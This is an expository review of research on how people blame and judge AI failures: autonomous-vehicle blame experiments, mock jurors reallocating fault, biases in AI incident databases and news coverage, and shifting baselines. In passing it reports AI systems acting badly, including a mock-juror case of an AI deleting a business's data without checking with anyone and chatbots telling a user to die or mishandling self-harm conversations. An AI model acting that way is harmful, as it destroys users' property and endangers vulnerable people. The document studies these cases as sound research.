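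A failure of one algorithm is good evidence about another when the two are alike. Two vehicles in one fleet can run identical software, and chatbots from different companies can run on the same underlying model. Longoni and colleagues argue that government systems are probably not alike, since agencies buy them from different contractors or build their own. The studies compare how far people generalise from algorithms and from officials, but they do not establish how far people should generalise from either. People may generalise too little from officials, since officials who follow the same bad rulebook will also make the same mistakes.

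The evidence on driverless vehicles is more indirect. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues asked people how much they trusted driverless technology and then had them read about incidents involving a particular vehicle. Their trust in that vehicle afterwards correlated at about 0.6 with their earlier trust in the technology. Among people who read about a human driver instead, the corresponding correlation was between 0.12 and 0.29. Zhang and colleagues infer that people judge human drivers individually but driverless vehicles as a class. They suspect that a single bad vehicle will therefore damage the reputation of all driverless vehicles, but they did not test this.

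*Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group at Cardiff University, did measure general attitudes before and after people read about incidents. Participants read nine stories about driverless vehicles. When each vehicle made a legal but risky manoeuvre and narrowly avoided a crash, trust in driverless vehicles in general rose. When all nine manoeuvres ended in a collision, trust did not detectably change, but only 32 people read that version, so the experiment could have missed a modest fall. People who read about illegal manoeuvres that ended in collisions did become less willing to use a driverless vehicle.

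### Identical crashes, different blame

Unlike trust, which concerns what a driver will do next, blame concerns what the driver has already done. In the 2023 Cardiff experiments, Zhang and colleagues asked 206 British adults to imagine themselves as passengers in six dangerous situations. Each situation had three endings: a near miss, a collision without injuries and a collision with injuries. Half of the participants read that an autonomous system was driving, and the other half read that an experienced person was. The stories were otherwise identical, and both drivers had an "impeccable safety record". After each story, participants rated the driver's blame on an 11-point scale.

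In five of the six situations, people blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver. In one of these, a child ran out from between parked cars, and the vehicle swerved and hit one of the cars. People blamed the human driver more in the sixth situation, where pedestrians stepped into the road from in front of a stopped bus. Across all the situations, people gave the autonomous system extra blame only when there was a collision, not after a near miss.

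Zhang and colleagues attribute the exception to whether a driver could have foreseen the danger. People who have just got off a bus often cross the road, so an attentive human driver should be ready for them. A child who darts out from behind a car gives no warning, so only a fast reaction can help. People expect machines to react faster than humans, and humans to be better at understanding a situation.

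To test this, the researchers gave 200 new participants four situations, each in one version with plenty of warning and another with little. In the version with plenty, a pedestrian stood at the kerb facing the road, looked both ways and stepped out. In the version with little, the pedestrian faced away from the road and stepped backwards into it. As predicted, participants blamed the autonomous system more when there was little warning, and the human driver more when there was plenty. The effect was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in blame, and it narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. The result is some evidence for the explanation, but the experiment needs repeating.

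*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers overall, in two studies with 198 and 317 participants. The paper compared simple driving situations with complex ones, which demand more skill, and with novel ones, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. In the second study, people blamed machines more in both complex and novel situations, while the result for simple situations was inconclusive. One might have expected leniency towards machines in novel situations, which are thought to be harder for them than for people.

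The second study also casts doubt on the idea that people blame machines for falling short of high expectations. Its participants thought the machine drivers were more likely than the human drivers to make a mistake. But they answered that question after reading five stories about crashes, which may have lowered their opinion of the machines. Franklin and colleagues conclude that they cannot explain the difference in blame, though they consider it possible that people hold machines to a higher standard regardless of expectations.

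In the second study, participants blamed the machine significantly more than the person in only two of the five stories, taken separately. The difficulty of the situation had a large effect on how much they blamed both machine and human drivers. On a scale from 0 to 100, average blame for mistakes was about 73 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

### Breaking the rules, and refusing to

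In the 2026 Cardiff study, Zhang and colleagues described vehicles that crossed the line in the middle of the road, for example to avoid a pedestrian or pass a cyclist. In the first experiment, with 129 participants, the line was broken and crossing it was legal. People blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver in emergencies, and blamed the two about equally in calmer situations. In the second, with 152 participants, the line was solid and crossing it was illegal. People blamed the autonomous system more in both kinds of situation, rating its blame at 4.54 out of 10 on average, against 3.86 for a human who did the same.

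The third experiment tested whether people blame an autonomous system less when it obeys the rules, as they should if they dislike machines that break them. The 171 participants judged drivers who stayed in their lane and braked or waited, and they still blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver. A manufacturer cannot avoid the extra blame just by programming its vehicles to obey every rule.

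Luck affected people's ratings much more than whether the driver was a human or a machine. Each story in the first two experiments ended with something the driver could not control, such as another car backing out of a driveway. After an illegal manoeuvre, people gave the driver an average of 5.49 if the cars collided and 2.90 if they narrowly missed each other. That gap of 2.59 points is almost four times the gap between machine and human. Psychologists call it outcome bias when people judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. The bias affects judgments of human drivers too, but salient AI failures are mostly cases that ended badly, so people judge the system's decisions more harshly than if they had ended well.

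Participants in these experiments were members of the public. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2021) gave similar cases to sitting American trial judges. The judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human driver and treated the injuries it caused as more serious.

### When a person shares the controls

The pattern can reverse when a person and a machine drive together. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to assign blame for crashes of cars with shared control. When only one driver made a mistake, people mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human.

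Zhang and colleagues summarise other studies of shared driving, which found that people divide blame according to how much control each party seemed to have. In an experiment by Liu and Du, however, people blamed an automated system that was solely responsible for a crash more than a human who was solely responsible for one. But their story attributed the machine's crash to a "malfunction" and the human's to "inattentiveness", so the wording may have produced the difference.

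People also sometimes judge machines less harshly than people outside driving. Longoni and colleagues cite experiments in which consumers were more forgiving of a company when a scandal was caused by an algorithm rather than an employee, and in which discrimination by an algorithm provoked less outrage than discrimination by a person. In such cases, using a machine can reduce the blame an organisation receives.

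The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator may likewise absorb responsibility for the failure, which protects the system and its makers, even if the operator had little real control over the system. A safety driver who has watched a nearly faultless car for months, and then has two seconds to intervene, might be in this position.

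Awad and colleagues' findings show how one crash can give a misleading impression in either direction. If people blame the operator, they may overlook a fault in the machine that will recur in other cars. An investigator who wants to know how safe a partly automated car is needs to count the crash regardless of who was to blame. The findings don't show on their own that people treat operators as crumple zones, because the human drivers in the stories had made real mistakes.

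### When the law has no place for the AI

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant, share the blame in court or pay compensation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the fault that people would otherwise assign to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four cases involving generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. In the four cases, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, a weight-loss plan harmed a man with kidney problems, an author's unpublished manuscript leaked, and an AI system deleted a business's data.

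The jurors first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear legal fault, and asked the jurors to divide it again among the remaining three. Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks for both their cases, 69, or 36 per cent, had given the AI some fault in at least one case.

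The jurors did this for different reasons. One gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault because it deleted the data without checking with anyone, and thought the company was not directly involved. Another gave the AI 35 per cent but noted that it could delete the files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Jurors who saw more human-like qualities in the AI systems they used every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI.

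Three jurors in the manuscript case began with the same division of fault but redistributed it very differently. The last column applies a common American rule to a $100,000 loss. The rule reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault.

| | Author (victim) | AI company | User | AI system | Author would receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
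| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a | $90,000 |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a | $88,000 |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a | $75,000 |

The first juror moved the AI's whole share to the company. The second increased everyone's share in roughly the same proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share and lowered the company's, so the author would receive $15,000 less than under the first juror's verdict. Some states still apply an older rule under which a victim with any fault receives nothing, so a shift of one percentage point there could cost the author the whole sum.

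How common such shifts are depends on the benchmark. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of the individual judgments. One benchmark assumes that the company should take over the AI's whole share, as an employer takes on an employee's. By that benchmark, fault moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 judgments (73 per cent), and the victim's share grew in 40 of them. The other assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion. By that benchmark, fault moved to the victim, the user or both in 26 of 95 judgments (27 per cent), and the victim was worse off in 13. American courts usually use the proportional method when one of the parties at fault cannot pay, so the lower figure is a reasonable minimum.

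Some of these shifts may have nothing to do with the AI. No group of jurors divided the fault a second time without being told to leave the AI out, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that instruction from jurors simply changing their minds. About a quarter of the 97 judgments concerned the kidnapping and the weight-loss plan, which the researchers wrote so that the company did nothing to cause the harm. Jurors who moved the AI's share to the user in those cases may have been following the facts. No juror judged a version with a human in the AI's place, so we cannot tell from this study whether people blame AI more than they would blame a person.

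Nguyen and colleagues propose that when several careless parties cause harm with generative AI, the victim should be able to collect full compensation from any one of them. This would help a victim when fault has shifted from the AI to a user who has no money. They acknowledge that it would not help when the fault has shifted only to the victim.

### What decides where blame falls

Several of the apparent contradictions between the driving experiments disappear once the situations are set side by side.

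| Who was driving | Situation | Who received more blame | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person or a machine alone | Danger with little warning | Machine | Zhang and colleagues (2023) |
| A person or a machine alone | Danger with clear warning signs | Person | Zhang and colleagues (2023) |
| A person or a machine alone | Novel or complex situation | Machine | Franklin and colleagues |
| A person or a machine alone | Legal manoeuvre without an emergency | No clear difference | Zhang and colleagues (2026) |
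| A person or a machine alone | Illegal manoeuvre, or failure to make one | Machine | Zhang and colleagues (2026) |
| A person and a machine together | Both make a mistake | Person | Awad and colleagues |

Who controls the vehicle seems to affect blame most. People usually blame a machine that drives alone more than a person who drives alone, but they blame the machine less when a human shares the controls and makes a mistake. Whether the danger was foreseeable can reverse the usual result even when there is only one driver, because people expect humans to anticipate trouble and machines to react quickly to it. Franklin and colleagues' results for novel situations fit this account poorly, so it is at best incomplete.

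How much blame each party receives also depends on who else can be blamed. The mock jurors divided the AI's share among the remaining parties, including the victim. A crash involving a driverless taxi leaves fewer people to blame than an identical crash involving a car with a safety driver, so the taxi's maker may receive more of the blame. As companies remove human supervisors, public anger could shift towards the technology even if the vehicles' rate of harm stays the same.

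People who assign extra blame to "the autonomous system" may really be blaming its manufacturer, a possibility that none of the driving experiments rules out. A driverless vehicle has a company behind it, while an ordinary car usually has just a driver. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. An experiment could test this explanation by comparing a company's driverless taxi with a taxi company's human employee.

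### From stories to verdicts

Nearly all of the evidence on blame comes from vignettes, short invented stories that lay out exactly what happened and that participants judge alone in a few minutes. In a real trial, the two sides dispute the facts, expert witnesses interpret the vehicle's data, and jurors hear legal instructions and deliberate together before they decide. Any of these could shrink or enlarge the difference in blame between machine and human. Many cases also settle before trial, and a settlement depends on what lawyers expect a jury to do.

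The mock jurors worked under slightly more realistic conditions because they had to apply legal tests of fault. In a final stage, Nguyen and colleagues also explained how the law would convert the jurors' fault percentages into money. For some jurors, a small change in the percentages would have greatly changed the payment. Jurors moved the fault across the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 such judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only about rules without such thresholds. Jurors' views of fault therefore seem fairly stable once formed, but these jurors did not deliberate with others or face a real victim.

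Public expectations can influence court rulings. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act of 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are "entitled to expect". Zhang and colleagues point out that this standard leaves room for intuitions about what machines can do. If people expect a driverless car to react instantly, a court might count an ordinary human reaction time as a defect. But it could also decide that people are not entitled to expect that much.

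The size of the effects also matters for policy. Franklin and colleagues argue that small differences in blame could grow once people talk to one another, because people tend to adopt the majority view among their acquaintances, and journalists with the same leaning would influence many readers. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

Without such amplification, the bias in blame looks too small to hide a large gain in safety. The invented AI system described earlier injures 200 people a year where humans would have injured 1,000. In the Cardiff experiment on illegal manoeuvres, which found a clear difference, people gave the machine about 18 per cent more blame than a human for the same act. If blame ratings could be added up, the system's 200 injuries would attract as much blame as about 235 injuries by people, less than a quarter of the blame for 1,000. This calculation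 is crude, since a rating of 4 need not mean twice as much blame as a rating of 2. By contrast, in Lehner and Yeo's screening example, the misses that people noticed outnumbered the hits they noticed by 13 to 1. If real cases are anything like that, judgments about the safety of AI depend much more on which cases people hear about than on how harshly they judge each one.

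## Which AI failures reach the news and the incident databases

Most people learn about AI failures from the news. So do most researchers who try to count them, because they use incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms drawn mostly from news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six stages that a harm must pass through to appear in one. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and someone must record it. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident.

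A harm that fails at any stage doesn't reach the database, so modest differences in the chance of passing each stage compound. Suppose one type of harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage and another has a 50 per cent chance. About 53 per cent of the first type would reach the database, but only 1.6 per cent of the second. If the two types were equally common, the database would contain 34 cases of the first for every case of the second. These percentages are invented, and Mengesha and colleagues don't offer measured ones.

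### A crash, a chatbot and a credit score

Mengesha and colleagues give a fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle as an example of a harm that is very likely to be included. Such a crash is hard to overlook, the police and a regulator write reports, and it is clear that software was driving. Their other example is a chatbot that gives an American user a shocking reply, which spreads on social media until the company makes a statement. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a real such case from November 2024, when a graduate student asked Google's Gemini for help with his studies and it told him to die. He had the message in writing, and he told CBS News about it.

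At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. An applicant who is turned down sees only her own refusal and may well put it down to her income. The lender has the data that would reveal the pattern but no reason to publish it. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist reports it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

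Some less visible harms do reach the news and the databases, usually because someone with resources looks for them. Lawsuits over biased algorithms and harms found by academic researchers have a moderate chance of inclusion, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Allmendinger and colleagues' data include a 2020 study in which five companies' speech recognition systems made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The study is a single entry, though it concerns everyone the systems misheard. Another entry concerns independent Turkish news outlets, which lost 60 to 80 per cent of their traffic from Google after it changed its search algorithms. Unlike most people with a bad credit score, news outlets can measure and publicise their losses.

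How much publicity an AI error gets can depend more on what happens next than on the error itself. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) describes a weapons-detection system at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues consider the mistake ordinary and attribute the severity of the incident to the school's procedure, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before the police responded. If a guard had looked at the image and dismissed the alarm, the mistake would probably never have become known outside the school.

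### How the databases collect their entries

Three databases supply most of the data for this research. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository both take submissions from the public. The third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The table shows how many entries Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues took from each in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026).

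| Database | How reports arrive | Who decides what to include | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit them | Human editors | 1,200 |
| AIAAIC repository | People submit them | Human editors | 1,478 |
| OECD monitor | Software gathers them from a news platform | Language models | 7,027 |

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and that most of them had come across an article and sent it in. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 of the database's incidents and found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports. The most prolific were current or former editors. Seven incidents concerned ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and Richards and colleagues suspect that the prominence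 of policing may partly reflect what a few editors chose to submit.

The number of reports attached to an incident ranges from 1 to 58. Richards and colleagues advise against using this number as a measure of media attention, because one person often submits all the reports on an incident. One such contributor said they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time.

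The OECD monitor covers far more news, but its automated process splits single events into several entries. It processes articles in four-day windows, so a story that resurfaces weeks later because of a lawsuit can become a new incident. It also picks up articles about general trends or possible dangers. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm. Quoting the total of 14,530 as the number of AI harms therefore includes thousands of events in which no harm had occurred.

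Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for incidents in which chatbots had encouraged American users to harm themselves or had failed to discourage them. The search produced 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that described a general pattern, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. That difference of two cases is too small to establish a trend, even though the number of matches had risen nearly tenfold.

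The AI Incident Database, by contrast, contained 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Two entries accounted for nearly all of these harms, and one of the two was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Three other entries were reports of safety tests. An "incident" can therefore be a death, a test in which nobody was hurt, or a summary of thousands of conversations.

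Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor and 2,872 from the other two. Allmendinger's team used language models to decide whether records described the same event and kept doubtful matches separate, so some duplicates probably remain. Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove duplicates between databases, so some of their 9,705 entries describe the same incident.

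The choice of database can also change how large a problem appears. Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The true gap may be smaller, because each incident counts towards only one database even if several recorded it.

### Whose failures are recorded

Richards and colleagues found that the reports in the AI Incident Database came almost exclusively from English-language media. Sixteen names of large technology companies and their products, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Tesla, accounted for 35 per cent of the 962 incidents they studied. Tesla crashes made up 41 of the incidents.

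Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of their 9,001 incidents to companies that file reports with the US financial regulator. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76 per cent of the matched incidents but only about 16 per cent of the full collection, because most incidents involved no company that files these reports. The 76 per cent figure also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any of the listed companies except Alphabet.

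Both research teams warn that these databases are not representative, and Allmendinger and colleagues say they over-represent large, English-speaking companies. That is likely, given where the reports come from, but each company's share of incidents is not enough to prove it, because a company with a large share of all AI use should also have a large share of the incidents. Google's products, for example, have billions of users. The 41 Tesla crashes are equally hard to interpret without knowing how far the cars drove with the software engaged.

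Companies seldom volunteer the missing information. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or less than 2 per cent, in their financial filings. They also tend to keep repairs private. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that lawsuits, fines and public statements are much more likely to make the news than engineering fixes or retraining. A reader may therefore learn that a system failed and that someone sued, but not whether the company has fixed the fault.

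### What a rising count can mean

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count of incidents combines three quantities. We can write this as:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm is recorded

Wider use alone can raise the count, as in the first section's invented example. Greater interest from journalists can also raise it, even if harm doesn't increase. The count can rise while a system becomes safer per use, if use grows faster than safety improves. Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose estimating exposure separately before drawing conclusions from a trend.

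*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes a rough comparison of incidents and usage for advanced general-purpose AI. Its incident index combines AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on rule-breaking content and accounts. Its usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the volume of text and other data processed, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent.

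The result depends heavily on whether people kept reporting incidents at the same rate. Entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over the period, while businesses' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so recorded incidents per dollar fell by 91 per cent. A 91 per cent fall in either harm per dollar or the chance of a harm being recorded would alone produce the same counts. Trout and colleagues suspect that the reporting rate has declined, because individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. If so, safety has improved less than their index suggests.

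One comparison in the analysis uses OpenAI's own count of reports and actions against harmful content rather than news coverage. Between 2024 and 2025, that count rose 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the count per message fell by only about 12 per cent. The comparison covers a single year. A company that looks harder for violations will also find more of them, so harm per message may have fallen further. The combined index has only three yearly data points, and it mixes harms that happened with attempts that the companies stopped. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in showing that the risks are manageable. Even so, the analysis is a useful warning against treating a rising number of incidents as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous.

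### What newspapers choose to cover

Researchers need an independent count of what happened to measure how selective the news is. They have no such count for AI harm, but they can use official statistics for deaths. Lichtenstein and colleagues used these statistics to check a newspaper in Oregon, which over-reported homicides. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979), in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, extended the comparison to a second newspaper, in Massachusetts, and found much the same pattern. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the newspapers ran more than three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about deaths from disease. They also ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed nearly 100 times as many people.

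The pattern appeared in two newspapers on opposite coasts, so it probably reflects what journalists in general consider news rather than one editor's tastes. A homicide happens at a particular time and place and has a victim and a culprit, whereas a death from diabetes follows years of illness and tells people outside the family nothing new.

Car crashes are sudden too, but news reports can hide how common they are. In *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting*, Kelcie Ralph and colleagues (2019) analysed 200 local news articles about drivers hitting pedestrians or cyclists. The articles generally treated each crash as an isolated event and tended to shift attention and blame from the driver to the victim. They rarely quoted planners, engineers or other experts who could have explained what the crash had in common with others.

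The findings of Ralph and colleagues, who did not study autonomous vehicles, suggest another reason why the human baseline is hard to see. Even when a newspaper reports a crash by a human driver, readers are unlikely to take it as evidence about human drivers in general. Readers of an article about a robotaxi crash are more likely to wonder whether robotaxis are safe, because the technology is what makes the crash newsworthy. Equally long articles about the two crashes could therefore have different effects on what readers believe.

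It is plausible that a robotaxi crash gets many times the coverage of an equally serious crash involving only human drivers, but no published study appears to have measured the difference. A researcher could do so by taking all reported crashes in one city, matching them by severity, and counting the articles about each. The stalled Waymo cars in San Francisco received heavy coverage, but a single example cannot establish the size of the difference.

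Some evidence also suggests that bad news does not dominate the coverage. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann, 2026), a joint study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament's science media service, analysed 2,921 articles from 2024 and 2025 on popular news sites across all 27 EU countries. Software classified 47.3 per cent as neutral, 38.2 per cent as positive and 14.4 per cent as negative.

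The busiest day was 11 October 2024, after Tesla presented its Cybercab, a planned robotaxi. There were 53 articles that day, more than ten times the daily average. In the busiest month, October 2025, much of the news was about a partnership between Stellantis, Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn to build robotaxis. Damjanovski and colleagues grouped the articles by topic and found that 5.5 per cent were about the launch of Tesla's robotaxis and 1.5 per cent were about investigations of its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Negative coverage rose after safety controversies but usually soon fell again.

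News outlets have also covered prevented harm at least once. In June 2024, after researchers published a comparison of autonomous vehicles and human drivers, several outlets reported that the vehicles were generally safer, except when turning or in poor light.

These results count against the view that Europeans hear about autonomous vehicles mainly through crashes. They are weaker evidence of how the media treat the crashes. The sample includes all kinds of news about the technology, and the software judged tone only from headlines translated into English, so a sober headline about a death could easily count as neutral. Articles about product launches contain little about safety, so readers may still get much of what they know about safety from the one article in seven with a negative headline. During those two years, most of the robotaxis were in the United States and China, so European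 journalists had few local crashes to report.

### Opinion after the crashes of March 2018

Two fatal crashes in March 2018 let researchers study how such news affects opinion. On 18 March, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Five days later, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged hit a highway barrier in California, and its driver died. Each car had a person at the wheel who was supposed to supervise, so neither was strictly driverless.

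The American Automobile Association had asked US drivers in late 2017 whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and 63 per cent said yes. The figure rose to 73 per cent in April 2018 and was still 71 per cent a year after the crashes. Praveena Penmetsa and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, compared Twitter posts from before and after the two crashes and found that negative posts about autonomous vehicles had increased.

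Both results fit the idea that salient failures reduce trust, but neither proves that the crashes caused the whole change. The surveys had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news, and the crashes came too close together to separate their effects. People who post about a crash on Twitter are also a poor sample of the public. The surveys also can't show that people overreacted, because someone who had assumed that a test car would reliably brake for a pedestrian had good reason to become more afraid.

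The reaction also carried over to a different kind of vehicle. The surveyed drivers answered a question about fully self-driving cars, while the Tesla had only a driver-assistance system. Longoni and colleagues found a similar tendency in their experiments, where people generalised from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms.

### Sudden harms and slow ones

The evidence suggests that the news and incident databases overrepresent sudden harms relative to slow ones. This evidence is strongest for causes of death, where researchers could compare news coverage with official statistics. For AI, the conclusion rests mostly on how the databases work, because nobody knows how many slow harms they miss.

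Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures to estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm. They found only three individual cases in the OECD monitor. The two figures are not directly comparable, because those three cases involved actual violence or self-harm, and most of the bad responses presumably did not lead to any. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, tens of thousands of conversations went wrong in private, and hardly any of them could have become a news story.

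People who rely on the news may therefore overestimate the danger of a robotaxi and underestimate the danger of a chatbot or a credit model. Robotaxi crashes are already on record, so correcting the first mistake requires an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have caused instead. To judge a credit model, somebody would first have to look for unrecorded harm, for example by comparing the lender's decisions across postcodes.

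## How the standard of comparison moves

The formula for net harm uses a fixed human baseline, but in practice the standard people compare AI against changes. People stop noticing harm they are used to, imagine a better driver than the one the machine replaces, and call more things harmful as serious harm becomes rare. The true human baseline also changes as cars improve and professionals gain or lose skills.

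### Harm that people have grown used to

In a 1995 article, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome" among his colleagues. Each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. The stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation began work, and those researchers took the smaller stocks as normal. A collapse that took a century could therefore look to each generation like a modest decline.

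Something similar may have happened with road deaths. No American driver can remember a time when cars didn't kill tens of thousands of people a year, so another hundred deaths today seem normal. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) note that about 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, and that no other death received nearly as much attention as the one caused by Uber's test car.

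The parallel with fish is inexact because American road deaths have fallen from about 55,000 a year in the 1970s. Drivers have not forgotten a safer past the way Pauly's colleagues forgot that the seas once held more fish. But they may still treat the level of deaths they grew up with as natural. A death caused by a driverless vehicle is not part of that level, so people compare it with no death at all. Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because newspaper readers also learn very little from one more ordinary crash.

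If driverless vehicles one day do most of the driving, people who grow up with them may see a much lower death toll as normal and forget how many people human drivers used to kill. The same habit could also work in AI's favour, because people who grow up with chatbots that occasionally give dangerous advice may come to accept it, as drivers now accept car crashes.

### Comparing the machine with an idealised driver

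Slotkin argues that people measure a new technology against an idealised version of themselves. Shariff and colleagues tested a similar idea in three studies with a total of 4,566 participants.

The first study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans. Half said how safe a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about an Uber or Lyft with a human driver. The scale ran from 0 (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100 (no accidents). Each participant also estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove the way that participant did.

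The median estimate was 66 per cent. Only 11 per cent of people said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted a safer car, and these self-ratings predicted people's answers better than age or gender did.

These self-ratings are more plausible than they seem, because a few terrible drivers can make the average so bad that most people are safer than average. Suppose that 90 out of 100 drivers have one crash each in a decade and the other ten have 21 each. That makes 300 crashes, an average of three per driver, but there would be only 100 if everyone drove like the careful 90. Real drivers probably differ less than this. The scale also gave people no way to rate themselves as worse than average, and Shariff and colleagues suspect that many misread it.

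In the second study, 896 Americans instead estimated what share of the country's drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76 per cent, so about half of the respondents placed themselves in the safest quarter, even though no more than half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, however unevenly crashes are spread. People who rated themselves as safer again demanded more safety, and people generally demanded more of machines than of human drivers. The exception was at the bottom of the scale, where 19 people would have ridden in a self-driving car that drove as badly as the worst 1 per cent of drivers, but only one would have accepted a human driver that bad.

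The third study, with 1,925 people, tested whether high self-ratings cause the high demands. Half of the participants first read that people tend to overrate themselves, including as drivers. These participants then placed themselves at about the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other half, and became less demanding of human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not detectably change. Overall, people wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent.

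This fits Slotkin's explanation poorly. An inflated self-image seems to raise the standard people set for other human drivers, but the extra demand on machines probably has another source, such as algorithm aversion. The timing may also matter, since the researchers recruited these participants in May 2018, two months after the fatal Uber and Tesla crashes. The answers also don't translate directly into a legal threshold. A car that is safer than 79 per cent of drivers does not necessarily have 79 per cent fewer crashes, and people's stated demands may differ from what they do when offered a cheap robotaxi ride.

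### Definitions that widen as harm becomes rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not blue. Students who saw a steady mix did not change their judgments.

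In further experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they paid people to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed. The effect also appeared with more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people saw more neutral faces as threatening. In the last study, participants reviewed 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics board. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

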